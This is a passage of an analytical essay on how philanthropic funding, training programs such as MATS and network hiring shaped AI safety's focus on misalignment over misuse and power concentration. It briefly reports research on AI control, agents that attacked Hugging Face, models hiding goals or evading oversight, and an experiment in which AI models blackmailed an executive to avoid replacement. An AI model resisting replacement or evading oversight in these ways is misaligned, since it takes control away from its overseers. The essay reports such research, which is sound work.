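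The plan makes the most sense if the main danger is a mistake, since the people who build a system are well placed to prevent one. Someone who mainly feared that a small group would use AI to take control would first have asked whether a leading AI company needed more money and allies. Open Philanthropy mentioned misuse in discussing how openly OpenAI should share its technology, but it did not address OpenAI's own power in its published summary.

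In 2019 Open Philanthropy made an even larger grant, $55 million over five years, to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. The center could employ and train the kind of people Dewey had found to be scarce in 2017, so Open Philanthropy was apparently acting on a gap it had noticed. This supports the view that it was willing to widen its priorities when it saw good reason to.

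### How an early judgment lasts

In 2019 Open Philanthropy also gave $250,000 for a summer program that students connected with Stanford wanted to run for software engineers interested in AI safety. The program became MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. These alumni can apply for later grants, supervise new students and advise donors, and far fewer people can now do the same for a threat that had no such program in 2019.

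Redwood Research, which develops ways to control AI systems even if they try to subvert those controls, has a similar history. Open Philanthropy gave it $9.4 million in 2021, and in 2026 the funder's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that such infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". When OpenAI wanted outsiders to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, it brought in people from METR and Redwood. One of the three investigators, Ajeya Cotra, had worked at Open Philanthropy until 2025. Early grants therefore helped determine who was available five years later to examine new evidence about misalignment.

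A dominant donor also influences the other donors. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2024 at $63.6 million. The next two funds on its list, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, gave $13.2 million and $4 million, so Open Philanthropy supplied nearly four-fifths of the combined total. The Long-Term Future Fund also depended partly on Open Philanthropy, which had provided about 40 percent of its money in 2022.

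As early as 2017, Open Philanthropy worried that a group that gets most of its money from one donor may end up accountable only to that donor. It said it was less comfortable with its share of other AI grantees' budgets than with its share of OpenAI's. In October 2025, shortly before it was renamed Coefficient Giving, it conceded in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* that it and Good Ventures held a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy, and that other funders could correct their blind spots. It was already advising more than 20 other donors on AI safety. Some grantees also want Good Ventures to supply less than half of their budget, so a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give one more. The new donor's money then supports a group that Good Ventures had already chosen.

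Donors may be less powerful than these figures suggest. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient's staff report that large gaps remain mainly because they and other funders receive few promising applications for most of the work they would like to see. But earlier grants helped to create the supply of applicants, so this explanation is largely compatible with the one about donors. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that planning new projects and finding people to lead them takes far more staff time per dollar than other grantmaking, so a funder such as Coefficient, with $1 billion to spend and too few staff, also has a practical reason to expand existing fields.

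Some research has also grown without much help from donors. The 2026 dataset lists only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, but it shows papers on the topic rising from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, though general grants to organizations probably paid for some of them. AI companies pay for a good deal of safety research themselves. By one rough estimate, safety work at four companies cost about $32 million in 2023, compared with $46 million from Open Philanthropy. Donors influenced these companies too, partly by paying to train their staff, but they did not set the companies' budgets.

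### FTX and other changes in funding

The FTX Future Fund came closest to being a second dominant donor. It opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By one estimate, it had awarded roughly $32 million to AI safety by August, though some of those grants may never have been paid. The best-documented grants look much like Open Philanthropy's. Redwood received $6.6 million, a nonprofit called Ought received $5 million for an AI research assistant, and a Cornell mathematician received $1.5 million for work on alignment theory. Smaller sums paid for a course in machine learning safety, a survey about when AI would surpass people, and prizes for making AI systems harder to fool. The prizes have some bearing on misuse, because attackers try to fool AI systems, but they totaled just $30,000.

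FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. Groups that had counted on promised grants did not get them, and some that had been paid in the preceding months had to return the money. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* estimates that funding fell several hundred million dollars a year short of expectations, across AI and other causes. Five new grantmaking groups had appeared by the following year, but four of them together committed less than $10 million for 2023, replacing only a small part of the lost funding. Redwood survived, receiving $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and $5.3 million in 2023.

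FTX's collapse is a weak test of whether money kept misalignment as the field's top concern, because the Future Fund seems to have backed much the same AI work as Open Philanthropy. A collapse of Open Philanthropy would have been far more informative. The effects of FTX's collapse are also hard to isolate because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, and governments suddenly wanted advice about AI. Recorded grants for governance rose from $10.3 million in 2022 to $18.4 million in 2023, more likely because of ChatGPT than the bankruptcy.

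The recent growth in funding is another possible test. Coefficient's grants for technical safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Berger explained that better AI systems had made experiments more useful, so money and talent had replaced good research ideas as the main bottlenecks. Coefficient was responding to evidence, although it was slow to act, as it admits.

Coefficient has so far kept roughly the same balance between AI and biosecurity, though its new money gave it room to change. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants, which help prevent natural pandemics and deliberate misuse of biology, rose from $30 million to $65 million over the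 same two years, and to more than $150 million in the 2026 figures so far. The ratio of AI to biosecurity funding was 5.6 to 1 in 2024 and 5.4 to 1 in 2025, and it looks only slightly higher in 2026.

A funder would produce a steady ratio like this whether it enlarged every budget out of habit or chose the split carefully, so the ratio doesn't favor either explanation. If the value of extra effort is pt/n, as in the earlier example, the best split between two threats depends on their likelihood and tractability, not on the total budget.

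### Where the new money comes from

The table shows one 2026 estimate of what the largest funders of AI safety gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main interests within AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Technical safety, governance, training and new organizations |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Advice to large donors, with its own funds for advanced AI and digital minds |
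| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, effects on young people |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Extinction risk from AI, including ways to restrict AI |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Academic research |

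These figures are rough, and some money may appear twice when one funder supports another. Coefficient's own total for 2025 is lower, at $351 million, probably because it covers a narrower set of grants. Among these six funders, Coefficient's share falls from about 75 percent in 2025 to 57 percent in 2026 because the others' giving is growing faster.

Two of the others do focus on a different mix of threats. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI, concentrates on four areas within AI. These include biosecurity and cybersecurity, which are largely about misuse, and the effects of AI on young people, which are a social harm. The foundation has hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its life sciences work, but Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the AI program. The foundation may have its own blind spot, since a part owner of an AI company can more easily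 worry about outside attackers than about the company's own power.

Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019, lists misuse first among its interests in AI safety. Its example suggests that donors who start with different concerns end up funding different threats, which is what a founder effect among donors would look like. However, Macroscopic may also have compared the threats and reached a different conclusion.

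The Survival and Flourishing Fund gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2025, it gave about $29 million of its $34 million to AI work and $2.5 million to biosecurity. In earlier years it spread its grants more widely, including to work on nuclear war. Tallinn's priorities include liability laws, limits on AI development and off-switches. He and Coefficient differ more on what to do about dangerous AI than on which danger to worry about.

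Governments have become large funders too. The 2026 dataset includes $159 million from Britain's AI Security Institute and $74 million from ARIA, a British research agency. Government money probably did not overtake philanthropy around 2023, although the dataset's compiler concluded that it did. The itemized grants behind that conclusion total about $335 million from all sources for 2024 through mid-2026, less than Coefficient says it committed in 2025 alone. Government money still matters because public agencies answer to ministers and legislatures rather than to Good Ventures.

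Anthropic's staff may be the largest new source of funding. The company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. In March 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated those pledges at about $37.8 billion. Coefficient has given away about $7 billion in its history. But the pledges cover all causes, and nobody can force the co-founders to keep them.

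Transformer, a publication whose main funder is Coefficient, expects donors at Anthropic to rely on advisers such as Coefficient and Longview. Busy, newly rich donors have good reason to pay for advice, and few advisers know the field. Coefficient also has strong personal connections to Anthropic through Karnofsky, who now works there and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its co-founders. Coefficient's partnerships team has grown from 2 people to 10. Berger denies that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation" and says it funds many of the same areas as the OpenAI Foundation.

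Transformer also expects this money to favor groups that test models or do alignment research over groups that want to halt AI development, such as PauseAI and MIRI. MIRI worries about misalignment as much as anyone, so the expected bias is partly about remedies. It could still affect the choice of threats, because people who study power concentration have to ask what an AI company's leaders might do with obedient AI, and the company's employees may not be eager to fund that work. Some recipients are trying to protect their independence. METR, for example, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives.

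Whether the new money changes the field's priorities depends largely on how many of the new donors decide for themselves. Suppose the dominant donor puts 80 percent of its money into misalignment, and the others would put in 50 percent if they chose independently. If the dominant donor supplies 57 percent of all funding, misalignment gets about 67 percent of the total. If a wave of new gifts cuts the dominant donor's contribution to 20 percent of the total, misalignment gets 56 percent. But if the other donors all follow the dominant donor's advice, misalignment gets 80 percent however much they give.

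## Recruitment and hiring through networks

Donors paid for many of the field's jobs, but the organizations they funded chose most of the people who filled them. These organizations often hired people they already knew or students of people they knew. If staff tend to hire people who think as they do, a priority can outlast both the founders and their arguments.

A typical recruit finds a forum or a student group, gets career advice, joins a training program with an established mentor, and gets a job on the mentor's recommendation. At each step, the people in charge may select newcomers who already hold the usual view of the threats, or they may teach it to those who don't. Either way the staff end up agreeing, but selection also hides disagreement, because the people who disagreed went elsewhere.

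### From a first encounter to a job

In a 2024 survey of people in effective altruism, only some of whom work on AI, about 18 percent had first heard of the movement from someone they knew and 16 percent from 80,000 Hours. Fewer than 10 percent named LessWrong, the site that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays, down from 39 percent in 2014. Newcomers are therefore much less likely than before to start with the founders' own writing.

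Respondents also named what had helped them get involved. Among the highly engaged, 61 percent mentioned personal contact with effective altruists, compared with 27 percent of the less engaged. Across all respondents, 59 percent mentioned 80,000 Hours, or 53 percent excluding those it had sent to the survey.

At this stage people mostly select themselves, since anyone can read a forum and anyone unconvinced by the arguments can stop. The AI Alignment Forum is stricter about membership. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a job in alignment is not enough to join, and would-be members must first earn "significant trust" from existing ones, for example by posting good work on LessWrong.

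Student groups do more teaching. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that people in a reading group may skim the texts and accept the conclusions without understanding the arguments. Some groups also screen students. One organizer explained that students had to take an introductory safety course before joining a research project, because otherwise the project might attract people who mainly wanted to make AI more capable. This requirement selects for interest in safety rather than in any one threat, though a safety course has to give some account of the danger.

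The clearest evidence of selection comes from MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort and about 120 got offers (MATS, 2026). Applicants had to rank AI risks and were scored from 0 to 100 on how closely their order matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* sorts 2,199 applicants into fifths by this score. In the highest fifth, 15.1 percent were shortlisted by at least one mentor's team, compared with only 3.8 percent in the lowest. The highest fifth made up about a third of all shortlisted applicants.

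Applicants who shared the program's view of the risks were much more likely to be admitted. That may not be why they were admitted, since someone who knows the field well enough to reproduce its ranking of risks has probably also done relevant research. The analysis also doesn't give the reference order, so it can't show that the screen favored misalignment over other threats.

The formula that decided which applicants for experimental research reached the mentors left out the risk ranking, but it favored people who were already close to the field. Research skill made up half of the total score, and it counted in full only if an applicant's experience directly matched the projects she wanted to join. If her experience was distant, her research skill score counted for only 60 percent of its value. Two applicants with identical raw scores could therefore end up 20 percent apart.

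MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* sorts applicants' references into eight types and finds that those from AI safety organizations had the strongest link with selection. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* uses an earlier cohort and finds that references predicted how well fellows did only modestly, and mostly because they overlapped with other information in the application. So a reference from inside the field seems to improve a candidate's chances more than it helps selectors judge who will do well.

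Once fellows arrive, they learn views as well as skills. In a 2024 survey of MATS alumni, 72 percent called mentorship the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, and 82 percent said the same of their peers. One respondent praised the chance of "rapidly internalizing the world-models" of experts. The organizers can influence which world-models fellows learn. After the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS planned to make interpretability less dominant and to support mentors in AI governance.

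According to MATS, its mentors come from organizations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood, METR and Britain's AI Security Institute, and more than 200 alumni have found jobs at these or similar ones. When alumni explained in 2025 how the program had helped them, 32 credited greater skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor, according to MATS. Respondents were probably more successful than average. Still, contacts and credentials seem to have mattered about as much as skills.

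Most alumni of MATS and similar programs stay in AI safety. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* used the LinkedIn profiles of more than 600 of them and found roughly the same proportion still working in the field as MATS reports, although it relied on judging by eye which jobs counted.

### An ethnography of the community

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied this route from the outside. Their ethnography, *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, appeared in the journal First Monday in April 2024. Ahmed explained in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, that the team began in 2022 by looking at who had received grants from the FTX Future Fund. They also examined 80,000 Hours and its job board, and Ahmed interviewed people in the community.

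Ahmed and colleagues analyzed four sites where the community recruits people and produces knowledge: career advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that recruitment and research reinforce each other. For example, a forecast that powerful AI is close could make a career in safety look urgent, and a new recruit might then post research on the forum where she read the forecast. A prize could also draw outsiders to work on a question the community has already chosen.

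Ahmed and colleagues argue that people from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Ahmed noticed that recruits tended to come from a few subjects, such as computer science, mathematics, philosophy and physics. They also read much the same books, including *Superintelligence*, MacAskill's books and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. In its summary of Ahmed and colleagues' work, Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* describes a culture focused mainly on the technical problem of aligning AI.

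Not everyone Ahmed interviewed identified as an effective altruist or believed in longtermism. In 2019 she met people who wore the movement's branded clothing but said they just liked the community. Ahmed thought many were looking for somewhere to discuss these ideas without stigma. If so, some of them may have joined for the community and adopted its views afterward.

The ethnography has serious limits as evidence about cause. Ahmed and colleagues set out to learn how the community develops and maintains itself, not whether different founders would have produced a different one. They deliberately excluded parallel groups such as AI ethics researchers, so they had no comparison group. They also started from people funded by a single effective altruist donor, and such people are likely to share some of his ideas. Finally, they studied the community about twenty years after the field began,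 when most members already held their views.

A notice from Princeton CITP, the university's center for technology policy, mentions a companion project on the daily work of alignment researchers, but that project also covers people who had already joined. To separate selection from teaching, someone would have to record newcomers' views before they joined and again a year or two later, and also follow the applicants who didn't get in. MATS has already done the first part by recording how 2,199 people ranked the risks before the program started.

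### Hiring people you know

The article in Transformer gives examples of how small the circle is. METR grew out of another alignment nonprofit. Its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it hired people who had worked at Coefficient, Longview and 80,000 Hours. The article also describes the popularity of mechanistic interpretability research, which Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, attributed to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Academics complained that newcomers were reinventing existing methods. These are examples rather than a count of hires, and they mostly concern methods, so they don't show that researchers focus on the same threats.

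Eight of the 17 AI safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the field was too insular, and four thought its members didn't think for themselves enough. Richard Ngo, one of the 17, said the field tends to favor people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants. But the interviewer found more disagreement than expected. Seven accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, while two explicitly rejected it. The interviewer had looked for a diversity of opinion, so the field as a whole may be more uniform than these 17.

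Employers in a young field have good reasons to rely on personal recommendations. No degree or license certifies an alignment researcher, and checking a stranger takes time. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a small research team, told Transformer that an unknown applicant is "literally a random person from the internet". A manager who expects powerful AI within a few years may not want to wait for a candidate to build a publication record. Even a good record might not show much about a candidate's ability. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers in a pilot study and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. When published work has been checked so little, it makes sense to ask a colleague whether a candidate is any good.

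Shared purpose matters too, especially for researchers who choose their own projects. But Ryan Kidd, of MATS, thinks that many operations roles, such as finance and human resources, need neither deep commitment to the mission nor specialist knowledge of AI safety. After 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS concluded that extremely selective hiring was keeping promising candidates out. It proposed standardized evaluations by mentors, which might help hiring managers trust the judgment of mentors they have never met.

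This kind of trust is mainly about ability and honesty, and it doesn't require agreement about threats. A manager could ask a trusted colleague to recommend someone whose main worry is power concentration, but so few people in the field work on it that the colleague may not know anyone suitable.

### How slowly the mix changes

Suppose 90 percent of a field focuses on misalignment, but only 40 percent of the suitable people outside it would. Each year, 80 percent of new hires mirror the current staff and 20 percent mirror the outside pool. In the first year, 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80 percent of the hires focus on misalignment. If the field doubles in size that year, its overall share falls to 85 percent. The next year, 76 percent of the hires focus on misalignment, and a second doubling lowers the field's share to 80.5 percent. The gap between the field and the pool shrinks by a tenth with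 each doubling, from 50 points to 45 and then 40.5.

At that rate, the gap takes between six and seven doublings to halve, and the field is by then nearly a hundred times its original size. By the headcounts given earlier, the real field doubled about every two years between 2022 and 2025, so halving the gap would take more than thirteen years at that pace. If the field stopped growing and the same mix of recruits replaced a tenth of the staff each year, the gap would shrink by only 2 percent a year and take about 34 years to halve.

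Network hiring therefore delays change, but prevents it only if outside hiring stops. If new hires always match the existing mix of staff, the share stays at 90 percent however large the field becomes. These numbers are invented, since nobody seems to have measured what proportion of the field's recruits come from outside its networks.

Screening for views has a more lasting effect than hiring friends because it changes the long-run share of the field that prioritizes misalignment. If outsiders who prioritize misalignment are twice as likely to be hired as other outsiders, they make up 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57 percent, of outside hires, and the share in the field approaches 57 percent instead of 40. Teaching can also raise this share. If the screen is fair, but half of the outside hires who arrive with another priority switch to misalignment after joining, the share approaches 70 percent.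 A priority could therefore survive indefinitely despite plenty of outside hiring if outsiders had to share the usual ranking to be hired or adopted it soon afterward.

### New recruits or changed minds

In the debate under his 2020 post, Garfinkel said he thought average views about AI risk had shifted within about three years. A colleague who remembered the period differently attributed the shift to younger recruits with machine learning backgrounds rather than to people changing their minds.

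Shah objected that he and others had switched to machine learning by choice. He stressed this because he sometimes heard a simpler story, that the two groups disagree because people who like mathematics join MIRI and people who like machine learning join an AI company or Russell's center at Berkeley. The commenter accepted the correction and admitted that he should perhaps have known better, since he had a background in pure mathematics but also preferred the machine learning approach. He still thought that more people with machine learning backgrounds were arriving.

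In the model, an influx of recruits changes average views slowly. If 20 percent of new hires mirrored the outside pool, a field that doubled every year would close only 27 percent of the gap in three years. Closing half the gap in that time would require about 41 percent. A rapid shift therefore suggests either that the field was much more open than in the model or that people already in it changed their minds. The 2020 survey supports the second explanation, since most respondents had lowered their own estimate for the scenario in *Superintelligence*. The commenter may still have been right that major conversions were rare. He had shared an office for months with people whose views he thought were badly wrong, and he had never discussed those views with them.

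Shah and the others had decided to work on misalignment and were choosing how. Someone who wasn't already worried about misalignment would have had little reason to compare MIRI's approach with the alternatives.

Deference can keep a priority in place even when many recruits come from outside, because people can adopt a view without examining the argument for it. If one person thinks a question through and nine others trust her, a newcomer meets ten people who agree and may count them as ten separate opinions. The commenter who recalled puzzling over thirdhand remarks around 2016 thought that he and the others would usually have done better to take an online course in machine learning, look up the facts or write down their own thoughts more precisely. His memories come from one circle, but the problem may have extended beyond it. In an interview for *Big Picture AI Safety* several years later,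 Ole Jorgensen suspected that many people were deferring without realizing it.

Some deference is sensible. The same commenter thought it right to give more weight to people with relevant expertise or experience, and a new researcher can do useful experiments without working out for herself why AI is dangerous. But expertise on one question doesn't always carry over to another. Someone who has studied neural networks for ten years is a good person to ask whether a method for detecting deception works, but may know no more than a historian or a security analyst about whether deceptive AI is a greater danger than a dictator who controls obedient AI.

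## Whether grantmakers favoured work they could evaluate

Grantmakers also rely on outside experts, and for some research there are hardly any. A company such as Zoom can judge its progress by its profits. The Centre for Effective Altruism can count the new contacts people report from its conferences, but Garfinkel points out that such counts may be a poor measure of how much good it does. Work on a danger that may be decades away is even harder to judge. Money might therefore go to the work that outsiders can most easily judge, even if nobody thinks it is the most important.

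### Equal scores, unequal estimates

Suppose the proposals a grantmaker receives have an average quality of 4 with a variance of 4, so about two-thirds of them lie between 2 and 6. She scores two of them at 10. One describes an experiment with a clear measure of success, and her errors in scoring such proposals have a variance of 1. The other describes a new theory, and her errors in scoring theories have a variance of 16. If quality and errors both follow bell curves, her best estimate of a proposal's quality starts at the average and moves toward her score by the fraction 4 / (4 + error variance). That gives 4 + 4/5 × 6 = 8.8 for the experiment and 4 + 4/20 × 6 = 5.2 for the theory. With a funding bar of 6, she funds only the experiment, even though she gave both proposals the same score.

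She has made no mistake, because a very high score from an unreliable reading is mostly luck. But the theory she rejected still had about a one-in-three chance of being above the bar, and such rejections add up over many proposals. An experiment needs an apparent score of 6.5 to get funded, while a theory needs 14. If experiments and theories are equally good on average, 16 percent of each deserve funding, but she funds 13 percent of the experiments and only 1.3 percent of the theories.

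Noise can also help a proposal, because it pulls her estimate toward what she already expected. Suppose she expects a quality of 7 from a group she trusts, and the group's new theory appears to score 4. Her estimate is 7 + 1/5 × (4 − 7) = 6.4, so she funds it. If the same group had proposed an experiment that appeared to score 4, her estimate would be 4.6 and she would turn it down.

### The review of MIRI's papers

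Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI are the best-documented case of a funder trying to judge work it found hard to evaluate. In 2016 it considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. MIRI was outside academia and its research often fell between academic subfields, so few people seemed qualified to assess it. Open Philanthropy therefore set up an unusually thorough review of five recent results that MIRI had chosen. All five came from MIRI's mathematical program, and four concerned probabilities for unproven statements.

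Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers (Amodei, Christiano, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt), and two of them read each of the four papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student, all anonymous, provided outside reviews. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and the advisers and grantmakers then discussed it for a day.

Most reviewers found MIRI's work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one paper on self-referential reasoning earned praise. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They generally didn't think that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for safety, and they agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

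Open Philanthropy turned down the larger grant but gave $500,000, "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". It was unsure of its assessment, partly because so few people could check it. It also expected other funders to neglect this kind of work, and it wanted a variety of approaches in the field. It gave MIRI credit for describing the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, and wanted to compensate its staff for the time they had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy thought someone could argue for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. To renew the grant after two years, it expected to need a "stronger and easier-to-evaluate case" for the theory, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit.

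MIRI (2016) called the criticisms reasonable in general, but suggested that it had explained the work badly or that the work's importance was hard to see from the papers alone. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, tried to explain what the reviewers had missed. One paper gave a way to assign probabilities consistent with logic, so that the probabilities of claims known to exclude each other never add up to more than 1. Another gave a way to learn from patterns, such as the apparently even distribution of pi's digits, without waiting for a proof. Soares agreed that neither was compelling on its own, but said they interested MIRI because the simple methods for the two goals conflicted. Trying to reconcile them had led to a more general result, logical induction, which the outside reviewers had not seen because it was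 still confidential. One reviewer objected that an algorithm in the papers would take exponential time. Soares replied that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms, and that earlier ideal methods could not be computed at all.

Soares had also predicted the reviews, giving the outside reviewers a 20 percent chance of rating the paper on logic "good" and an 8 percent chance for the one on patterns. MIRI expected lukewarm reviews whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, the reviews were very weak evidence of the research's value. Suppose reviewers are unimpressed by 80 percent of valuable research and 95 percent of research that isn't valuable. An unimpressed review would then lower the probability that the research is valuable from 50 percent to only 46 percent.

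Dewey considered this defense and mostly rejected it. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017), he wrote that the reviewers had generally described the papers' aims accurately, which would be surprising if they had misunderstood the papers. Academics had also taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, such as corrigibility, so its unusual style had not put everyone off. MIRI's work on decision theory did fit the defense, because Dewey thought it was good philosophy but few professional philosophers had become advocates of it. He gave a mature theory of highly reliable agent design about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if little other alignment research took place, and about 10 percent after allowing for the other research.

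### What persuaded the funder

A year after the first grant, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the yearly amount of the first grant. It did so mainly because a machine learning researcher had reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction very positively. The researcher was interested in AI safety and was regarded as outstanding in the wider field. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it skeptical of MIRI's research. In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 over two years. It saw the pros and cons much as before, and a committee on support for effective altruism set the amount by combining its members' judgments.

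MIRI probably received less money in 2016 because its work was hard to evaluate, though it is impossible to say how much less, since the advisers doubted the work's relevance as well as its quality. The 2017 increase also fits the model, because a strong opinion from someone with the right background is a much less noisy signal. But the funder gave MIRI $6.9 million over the three grants without ever being persuaded of the value of its main research. It would have stopped after the reviews if it had insisted on work it could evaluate.

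Trust seems to have made up much of the difference. After five years of conversations with MIRI's researchers, Dewey considered them thoughtful and dedicated and thought they shared Open Philanthropy's values, and he called their belief in the theory an "extremely important factor". In the example, they correspond to the group from which the grantmaker expects a 7. A stranger with the same papers would have started at 4 and needed an apparent score of 14. A funder that supports work it struggles to judge has to rely more on its opinion of the people, which favors people it already knows. The exception made for MIRI is therefore better evidence of a founder effect than of neutrality about how easy research is to evaluate.

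### Why a hard question can stay worrying

People choosing which threats to work on may instead have favoured those that were hard to evaluate. Garfinkel noticed that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyze. He argued that when people first hear of a possible catastrophe, it may be reasonable for them to give it something like a 10 percent chance of ending very badly by default. Better evidence would then make them less worried about nine times out of ten. If the risk is too hard to study, they never get that evidence and stay almost as worried as they were at first.

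Suppose a community starts with ten possible catastrophes and gives each a 10 percent chance of being a real threat, independently of the others. It can find out for certain whether nine of them are real but can learn nothing about the tenth. There is a 39 percent chance (0.9⁹) that all nine turn out to be harmless. In that case, the community will worry most about the tenth, although it knows no more about it than it did at the start.

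Garfinkel compared the evidence about misaligned AI with the evidence about climate change. Climate researchers have models with some proven validity and records of the effects of past temperature changes. Researchers studying misaligned AI had loose analogies, abstract arguments, the behavior of much simpler AI systems, and the single example of human evolution. Even if the risk was small, it was hard to see how anyone could become confident of that. Garfinkel did not think this made the community irrational. Someone can expect that clearer thinking would probably reassure her, yet still work on the problem because she can't rule out that it would alarm her.

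This helps explain why the community came to worry more about AI than about climate change, but it is a poor explanation for why misalignment got more attention than human power concentration, which is at least as hard to settle by experiment. Garfinkel also observed that people increasingly described the danger of misaligned AI as humanity "losing control of its future", which could happen even if AI systems did roughly what their users intended. His example was the Baruch Plan, a proposal for international control of nuclear weapons, which failed because of politics, not the design of the weapons. If a worry is too vague to refute, it may also not help people decide which threat to work on.

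Misalignment has become easier to study, so researchers can now begin to test the argument. According to Garfinkel, clearer evidence should usually have reduced worry about misalignment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 increased it, which should happen in about one case in ten. The difficulty of analysing misalignment may therefore have helped keep it a priority in 2015, but it is a weaker explanation for why it is a priority today.

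Garfinkel's argument concerns the choice of a threat, so it is compatible with the grantmaker's preference for clear results, which concerns the choice of projects. A community can worry most about a danger it can't measure and then spend its money on the parts of the problem it can measure.

### Problems that decision-makers can understand

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025), a longtime writer on AI risk, applied the idea of legibility to problems rather than proposals. He called a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough to hold back an AI system until someone solves it. Dai argued that solving legible problems could do harm, because companies would then release powerful AI sooner, while problems that leaders and policymakers had not noticed remained unsolved. He thought the most valuable work was making those problems understandable.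 He added that problems obscure to leaders are also more likely to be obscure to researchers and funders, who therefore neglect them.

Several readers disputed the assumption that leaders wait at all. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". The same reader suspected that legibility might be a fairly good guide to importance, in which case Dai's advice would draw scarce talent away from urgent problems. Others replied that legibility comes in degrees, and that working on a half-understood problem often makes it understandable. According to Dai's summary, Christiano had earlier made the related argument that researchers may have to align today's models before they can learn how to align much stronger ones.

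When readers asked for examples, Dai listed AI helping terrorists build biological weapons among the most legible problems for most AI companies. If so, misuse should have an advantage with funders who like problems they can understand. Power concentration, by contrast, appears in Dai's follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), which includes the danger that advanced AI systems will coordinate so well that resources and power become concentrated. Illegibility could therefore help explain why power concentration got little attention, but not why misuse got less than misalignment.

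Researchers can also deliberately make a problem easier to understand. In 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI models in a fictional company blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who told a journalist that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers". Misalignment is easier to explain today partly because it was already a priority, which led people to spend years and a lot of money on such demonstrations.

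### Experiments over theory

Being easier to evaluate could have helped experiments win out over theory within misalignment research, and helped misalignment win out over other threats. The evidence for the first claim is much better.

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and was not a list of the most important directions. It marked eight areas as its favorites, including tests of whether a model hides its goals during training and whether misaligned AIs could get around human oversight. It set a high bar for three others: conceptual work on the risks, new types of transparent models, and "new moonshots" for aligning superintelligence.

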